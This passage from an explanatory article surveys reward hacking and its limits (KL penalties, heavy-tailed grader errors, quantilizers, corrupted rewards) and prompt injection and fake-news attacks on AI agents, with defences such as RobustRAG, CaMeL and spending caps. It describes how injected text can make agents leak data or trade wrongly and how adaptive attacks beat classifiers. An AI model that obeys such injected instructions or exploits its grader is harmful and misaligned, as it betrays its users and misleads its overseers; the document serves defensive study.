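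AI judges on a panel can make the same errors, so their votes are not fully independent. When Kohli had a nine-judge panel choose the better of two answers, as a reward model does, the panel was worth only two independent votes. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they had access to the correct answers.

### A penalty for straying

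Developers can also limit how hard the system optimises the score, which is the counterpart of an action limit. The usual method in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which replaces the score of each answer with

score − β log(new probability / original probability)

where the original probability comes from a reference model, normally the system as it was before this training. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46.

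The evidence on how much the penalty helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the reference model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues had to set β to 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered final quality. With a group of five reward models and one of the two cautious rules, a β of 0.01 was enough and lowered quality by almost nothing.

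For best-of-n sampling, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing among the answers partly at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. With the right amount of randomness, quality stayed at its peak instead of falling. Finding that amount requires some measure of true quality, which another model supplied in the experiment.

### When the penalty fails

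A KL penalty discourages unusual answers but does not forbid them, so a high enough score can outweigh it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty useless if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the chance that a reward model overscores an answer by more than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a million. If training raises their share to one in 100, the average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.08. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹² answers. Raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. By exploiting rarer and larger errors, a system can reach any average score while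 staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their true quality has not improved.

This cannot happen when errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small increase in the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. They doubt that real reward models' errors are independent in this way.

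Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the highest-scoring text they found was only about 1.9 points above the average and extremely unlikely to occur naturally. These were small models, and later graders may behave differently. A simple precaution is to limit the range of scores, for example to "pass" or "fail", or to a mark from 1 to 10. The grader can still be wrong, but it can't make a single error large enough to outweigh everything else.

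### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one at random according to the original weights.

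Its guarantee has a short proof. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the quantilizer takes action a with probability

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

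expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution)/q

If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy that keeps harm this low for every possible harm function c achieves a higher expected score.

The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds even if an attacker who knows the design completely controls the grader, provided the attacker can't change the trusted distribution. The bound also rules out the trick with ever rarer errors. In the example above, training made an answer ten million times as likely, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely.

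Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance that an answer is chosen can't exceed the chance that it appears among the n answers, which is at most n times its original probability. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. With the 60,000 answers that Gao and colleagues tried, the guarantee is of little use unless the original system is almost perfectly safe.

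A quantilizer, which keeps only the actions that score above a threshold, may be harmless without being useful. Kwa and colleagues also found that, under slightly stronger assumptions about heavy-tailed errors, the average quality of those actions falls back to that of the trusted distribution as the threshold rises, because nearly all the top scores are mistakes.

The bound also weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. Suppose some harm requires three actions in a row, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. A person would take all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each action separately could do so every time, if each action ranks in the top 1%. Ranking whole three-step plans would keep the chance to at most one in 10,000, but the number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps.

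A quantilizer's safety depends on the trusted distribution. If ordinary human actions already carry a 1% chance of disaster, a bound of 100 times that allows a 100% chance and offers no protection. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Feedback from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some of the situations they can reach. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it report the maximum reward. If the robot stays there, it will keep getting high readings without doing any housework.

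No agent can solve this problem without some assumption about how the signal can go wrong. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a possible second world where each true reward r is instead 1 − r and the sensor errors produce the same readings. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

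Knowing that only a few states are corrupt is not enough to protect the agent. Suppose the robot reads a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one room is corrupt. Both readings may be right, the shower's true reward may be 0, or the kitchen's may be 1. The robot learns about each room only while standing in it, so it can never check the shower's reading against another source. Even an agent that knows its readings may be corrupt and reasons correctly from them can do almost as badly as possible.

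Suppose the robot can ask about both rooms from either one, and both times it is told that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If at most one room is corrupt, those values must be correct. If the two rooms gave different answers, the robot couldn't tell which was right. In general, when at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from more than 2q states, or from one state that the designers have made safe. The 2q threshold is the same majority condition that applies to redundant sensors.

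People can provide such feedback by carefully evaluating some of the agent's situations and giving it the results in the laboratory, where it can't interfere with the signal. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to run the tests on a separate machine whose files the agent can't edit. This prevents errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the score, but it doesn't correct a reward model that overrates lists, because the model will overrate them on any machine.

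When no independent feedback is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among the states with high observed rewards, as a quantilizer does. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of reward per step on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ordinary agent can lose nearly 1. This result assumes that high-reward states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

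### Checking the scores

Developers can look for reward hacking by scoring some of the system's answers with a held-out grader that wasn't used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the system is probably exploiting the training grader. The check is more reliable when the held-out grader is more independent of the training grader. Eisenstein and colleagues used two held-out graders, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that had never seen that data. The language model revealed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did.

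Even unrelated held-out graders can contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two graders from different model families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. Answers to the open-ended questions that one grader scored highly tended to get lower scores from the other, so the result of the check would depend on which grader the developer picked.

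A held-out grader also stops being held out once developers act on its scores. If they train 50 versions of a system and release the one that scores highest, they have done best-of-50 sampling against that grader.

Another kind of check looks at the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of any answer that differs from what the model typically produces, because reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar material. This also penalises answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good. An overrated answer that looks ordinary will still pass, as a stealthy attack on a sensor would.

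People can check a sample of answers themselves. If a system exploits its grader in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. At one in 100,000, the rate in the second heavy-tailed example, a 95% chance would require a sample of about 300,000. Inspecting the highest-scoring answers first is more efficient because the grader's largest mistakes collect there. Reviewers also make mistakes. Coste and colleagues cite studies in which people comparing two answers agreed only 60% to 75% of the time.

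Guaranteeing that a grader's errors are small takes far more checking than finding one error. Afrin and Shihab designed a statistical test to provide that guarantee, but 80 pairs of checked answers were too few to give a useful result, and they estimate that they would have needed about 100,000. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge can at most halve the number of answers whose true quality somebody has to establish, if the judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates.

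If a check finds a problem during training, the developer can stop and go back to an earlier saved copy of the system. Training therefore has a better safe state than an aircraft or an insulin pump, as long as the system is not yet in use.

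## Language-model agents that act on what they read

Once an AI system is in use, its developers no longer choose what it reads. An agent built on a language model may act on web pages, emails and tool results (the output of programs it calls, such as a search engine), and strangers can write much of that text. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents launched in September 2026 that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. They can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In November, Bonk's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they could also make purchases, though Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) notes that only a limited number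 of US subscribers had this feature at first. Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports that customers of Robinhood, a US stockbroker, can let AI agents trade for them.

### False facts and injected instructions

The text these agents read can steer them with false facts or with instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best kettle under $50. If a shop's page falsely claims that its kettle won a safety award, the agent may buy the wrong kettle while still trying to do what the user asked. In a prompt injection attack, the page instead contains instructions for the agent, such as to send the user's address book to the seller, and an agent that obeys them is no longer doing the user's task.

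A thermostat receives only a number from its sensor, and its own rule decides whether to turn on the heater. A false number can make it heat a warm room but can't make it unlock the front door. A language model, however, receives its rules as text, just like the material it reads. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, points out that the model gets a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing in it to separate the developer's orders from that material. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material, which makes obedience less likely but doesn't rule it out. A sentence in an email can therefore change the agent's rules, and the possible harm includes anything the agent has permission to do.

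The distinction can blur, because a false statement about what a task requires may work as an instruction.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of injected text rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detection may explain some of that rise. In July, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days.

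### Trading agents and fake news

Wang and Saxena compared false information with injected instructions, using a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent received price data and news and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. They added a short text to the news and counted the attack as a success if it changed the action or the number of shares. When they reran the agent with nothing added, none of 150 decisions changed, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the results.

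In Wang and Saxena's study of an agent that traded on news, false or slanted information changed 62% of decisions, while injected instructions changed only 14%. A fake story gave the agent a reason to act within its rules, whereas a command to abandon its trading policy conflicted with them. The 14% figure is a poor guide to other agents because Wang and Saxena used standard injected instructions without adapting them to the target, and their agent had no tools to misuse. The same instruction could do far more harm through an agent that can send email.

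Two invented reports of misconduct by a company's executives, each about 30 words long, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks every time. Surrounding a false story with up to 240 ordinary headlines didn't weaken its effect. Stories that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions, so the agent did check which company a story was about, but it did not check whether the story was true.

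More capable models helped only partly. Five strong attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o, and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-4o ignored fake market indicators, which contradicted its own data, but acted on 93% of the false reports about executives because nothing in its data contradicted them. Stronger models than these are now available, so the rates may be out of date.

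The way researchers present an attack can also distort the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when the test labelled the items as adversarial, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they looked like ordinary headlines.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports a lower rate from AutoRedTrader, a test that generated fake financial news and refined it according to the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Even a modest rate per agent can matter if many agents read the same feed. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market with 400 such agents. A single fake headline crashed it in every run, though a real market also has traders who would doubt the headline.

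### Shopping agents

An agent may recognise that a source is false and still be influenced by it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 ranked beauty products after retrieving a fabricated page about a dangerous ingredient. The model called the page unreliable, identified the product it was meant to promote, and wrote that it would disregard the claim. That product still rose from fifth place to second. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an agent's written explanation is weak evidence that a manipulation failed.

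Sellers' agents can produce false claims without anyone telling them to lie. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of software tools and were told only to compete for buyers. With every model tested, the claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, they became so inflated that the buyers, also AI agents, chose tools by their position in the list. Comparing more descriptions wouldn't have helped those buyers, because all the sellers had the same reason to exaggerate. *Toolflation* recommends that marketplaces check claims against how the tools behave.

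### Answering from each text separately

When an agent searches for information, it usually puts all the texts it finds into one prompt, so a malicious text can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each text separately and a program combines the answers. A false fact or an injected instruction in one text can then corrupt only one of the answers being combined.

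For a multiple-choice question, the program takes a vote. The result is certain to stay the same if

winner's lead among the honest texts > number of malicious texts

Suppose an agent retrieves ten texts, one of them malicious. If six of the nine honest texts support answer A and three support B, the attacker can raise B to only four votes, so A still wins. Like the median's guarantee, this holds whatever the attacker writes.

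Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the texts again.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 short-answer questions with a small model, Mistral-7B. With no attack, the defended model answered 71% correctly and the undefended model 69%. With one malicious text in ten, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer to only 38% of the questions. Against the prompt injections the researchers actually tried, the defended model answered 72% correctly and the undefended model 5%. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten texts are malicious, because useful honest texts must outnumber malicious ones.

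RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. Reducing answers to keywords also loses information. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies, its score from an AI judge fell from 78 to 65 out of 100, even without an attack.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids that loss by selecting texts instead of keywords. The model again answers from each text separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest group of texts whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes its final answer from those texts. If two groups are the same size, the program picks the one whose texts the search engine ranked higher.

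With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, this method scored 80 on biographies, compared with 81 for an undefended system. When the last of ten texts contained an injected instruction, ReliabilityRAG scored 79, RobustRAG 61, and the undefended system 10.

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the texts are malicious and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of excluding every malicious text approaches 1 as the number of texts grows. If the checker never makes a mistake, the method works as long as fewer than half are malicious. But the more texts there are, the more accurate the proof requires the checker to be. The chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest texts. That is about 6% for eight honest texts and 0.6% for 80. The checker they used was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard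 test, counting mistakes of every kind, and about 30% on a deliberately difficult one. The measured results are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

Newer work also tests small numbers of malicious texts. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and poisons one.

### When a majority doesn't help

As with sensors, copies don't count as independent sources. If six of ten websites repeat one false report, a majority vote will accept it. An attacker can also publish many pages, although a good search engine makes it harder to get them all into the top ten results.

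The method also rejects true information that only one source has so far. Nine older pages that describe the chief executive as in charge outvote the first report of a real arrest. This is acceptable for an agent that answers history questions, but a trading agent that waits for most of its sources to agree will usually trade too late.

Many tasks have only one relevant text. If a landlord emails new bank details, the agent can't check them against another page, so the agent or its user has to contact the landlord some other way.

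Using several agents instead of several texts gives mixed results. In Wang and Saxena's trading task, a single agent changed its decision in 75% of attacks. When three analysts with different roles reported separately to an agent that combined their views, the rate fell to 9%. When the analysts discussed the stock for two rounds, it was 74%, because the discussion made the false story look like a consensus. The analysts who reported separately all read the same news feed, so they had no independent evidence about the story. The improvement came from comparing the story with price data and passing on a more cautious summary.

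### Classifiers and attackers who adapt

Many developers use a classifier, a model trained on examples of ordinary and malicious text, to block injected instructions before the agent acts on them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four such classifiers and eight other defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to make a model break its own rules. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The study's attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including three of the four classifiers. Against the fourth classifier, they succeeded 71% of the time.

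Training the model to resist attacks did no better. Against one model trained this way, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every case.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on classifiers, feedback on how suspicious each attempt looked. Someone who sends one email to one stranger's assistant has neither, and the researchers still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the same product and then attack many users at once. If a million assistants read the same message and 1% follow its instructions, 10,000 users are affected.

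Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Classifiers for injected text don't address false facts, and no filter that sees only the text can reliably catch them. If a false report of an arrest uses the same words as a true one, the filter either blocks both or lets both through. Wang and Saxena found that removing certain signs of credibility from a false story could cut its success rate from 100% to zero, but genuine news has the same signs, so a filter that removed them would also make the agent miss real events. They suggest checking the story against a source outside the text, such as an official company filing or an independent news feed. Either check takes time, and genuine early reports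 often have no filing to confirm them.

### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can also decide what to do before it reads anything a stranger might have written. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain that one language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan, while another reads untrusted text and returns information in a fixed format. A program carries out the plan, labels every piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks those labels against a security policy before each action.

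Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the file he asked for in his last email." The planning model writes three steps: open Bob's last email, extract a file name, and send that file to Bob's address in the contact list. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, the model that reads the email can't add that step to the plan because it can return only a file name.

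But the file name may be wrong. If someone has broken into Bob's account and asked for a confidential file, the plan will fetch that file, and only the security policy can stop it from being sent. A plan to buy the cheapest kettle with good reviews can also choose one with fake reviews, even if every step runs correctly. Fixing the plan in advance stops injected instructions from changing what the agent sets out to do, but it does little against false facts unless the policy forbids untrusted data from deciding the action.

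Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, also note that CaMeL trusts the user's request, which may contain text the user copied from elsewhere. If CaMeL summarises a malicious document, the summary may include an instruction from the document, and the user might follow it.

### Security against completed tasks

Researchers often test these defences on the AgentDojo benchmark. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had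 to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, which may explain part of the gap between 67% and 30%.

Agents built on better models still complete fewer tasks under a security policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The models completed 13 to 17 tasks with the security policy off and four to six with it on.

Some tasks fail because the user has asked the agent to do what an attacker would want. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that tracks where data came from. Once the agent reads such a file, FIDES treats everything that follows as untrusted and blocks most banking actions. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the amount and the account number have to come from the file, so somebody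 must decide whether to trust it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) similarly found that some tasks require a weaker defence, and also found gaps in CaMeL's protection.

A score of zero in 629 measures how a defence performs against a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of evidence misleading, though they didn't test CaMeL. CaMeL's protection has a firmer basis than a classifier's because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it requires a correct policy and a correct program to enforce it.

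### Permissions and spending caps

A simpler restriction is to give the agent fewer powers. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward a user's messages, whatever it reads. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforced such permissions outside the model, and the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points. Permissions limit the harm from injected instructions most when the user's task needs few powers, and less when it needs the power the attacker wants. For example, an agent allowed to pay bills can still pay a false one.

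Spending caps limit the financial loss from both false facts and injected instructions, but they can't protect private information. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a typical false story made the agent place orders worth about $16,000 of its available $20,000. If the agent could spend no more than 5% of the account on an unconfirmed story, the same attack would lead to orders worth $1,000. Wang and Saxena recommend this type of cap but haven't tested one.

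*TradeTrap* (2025) offers some indirect support. It fed coordinated fake news to two trading agents for a month. The more flexible agent did noticeably worse than it had with genuine news, while one that followed a fixed procedure and spread its money across several investments stayed close to its normal results. The fake stories still influenced the second agent's decisions, so it was protected by its structure rather than by any ability to recognise them. Few designs have such limits. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found that none of the seven with published code enforced a limit on positions or losses outside the language model.

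### Asking a person

Many agents ask the user to confirm important actions. This works best when the request shows something the user can easily recognise as wrong, such as a payment to a stranger. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), for example, includes shops that add items to the cart without any action by the agent. A user who sees the final list and total price can spot the extra item. The list should come from the checkout system, since an agent misled by the page may describe the purchase wrongly.

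Confirmation is much weaker against false facts. A user who sees "Buy the award-winning kettle for $45?" has no more reason than the agent to doubt the award. Confirmation can also fail to stop injected instructions that work through something the user has already approved. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a malicious add-on changed how an agent used an approved WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to an attacker in what looked like an ordinary message.

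Frequent approval requests make people careless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user will approve harmless requests for about eight months, on average, before a malicious one appears. If by then the user reads only one request in ten, nine out of ten malicious requests will get through. An attacker could make the user careless sooner by triggering many harmless requests first.

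Tallam and Miller therefore suggest matching the check to the risk. The agent could read a calendar without asking, would ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file based on untrusted data, and would need stronger approval, such as a code from the user's phone, before sending money or email. They haven't tested this on CaMeL. The change would reduce the number of approval requests, but an assistant whose main job is to send email would still ask often, unless the user approved regular recipients in advance.

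OpenAI's dots combine several of these measures. Users can set their own rules for what a dot may do, each dot works in a protected workspace, and a separate check runs before it acts.

If a purchase goes wrong, it may be hard to establish what happened. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) explains that payment systems for AI agents record what the user authorised but not the decision that led to the purchase, and that the only record of the terms on the page is the agent's own. A shop could show the agent one price or returns policy and later claim to have shown another. A copy of the page, saved at the moment of purchase where neither the shop nor the agent can alter it, would let the user and the bank check which terms the agent was shown.
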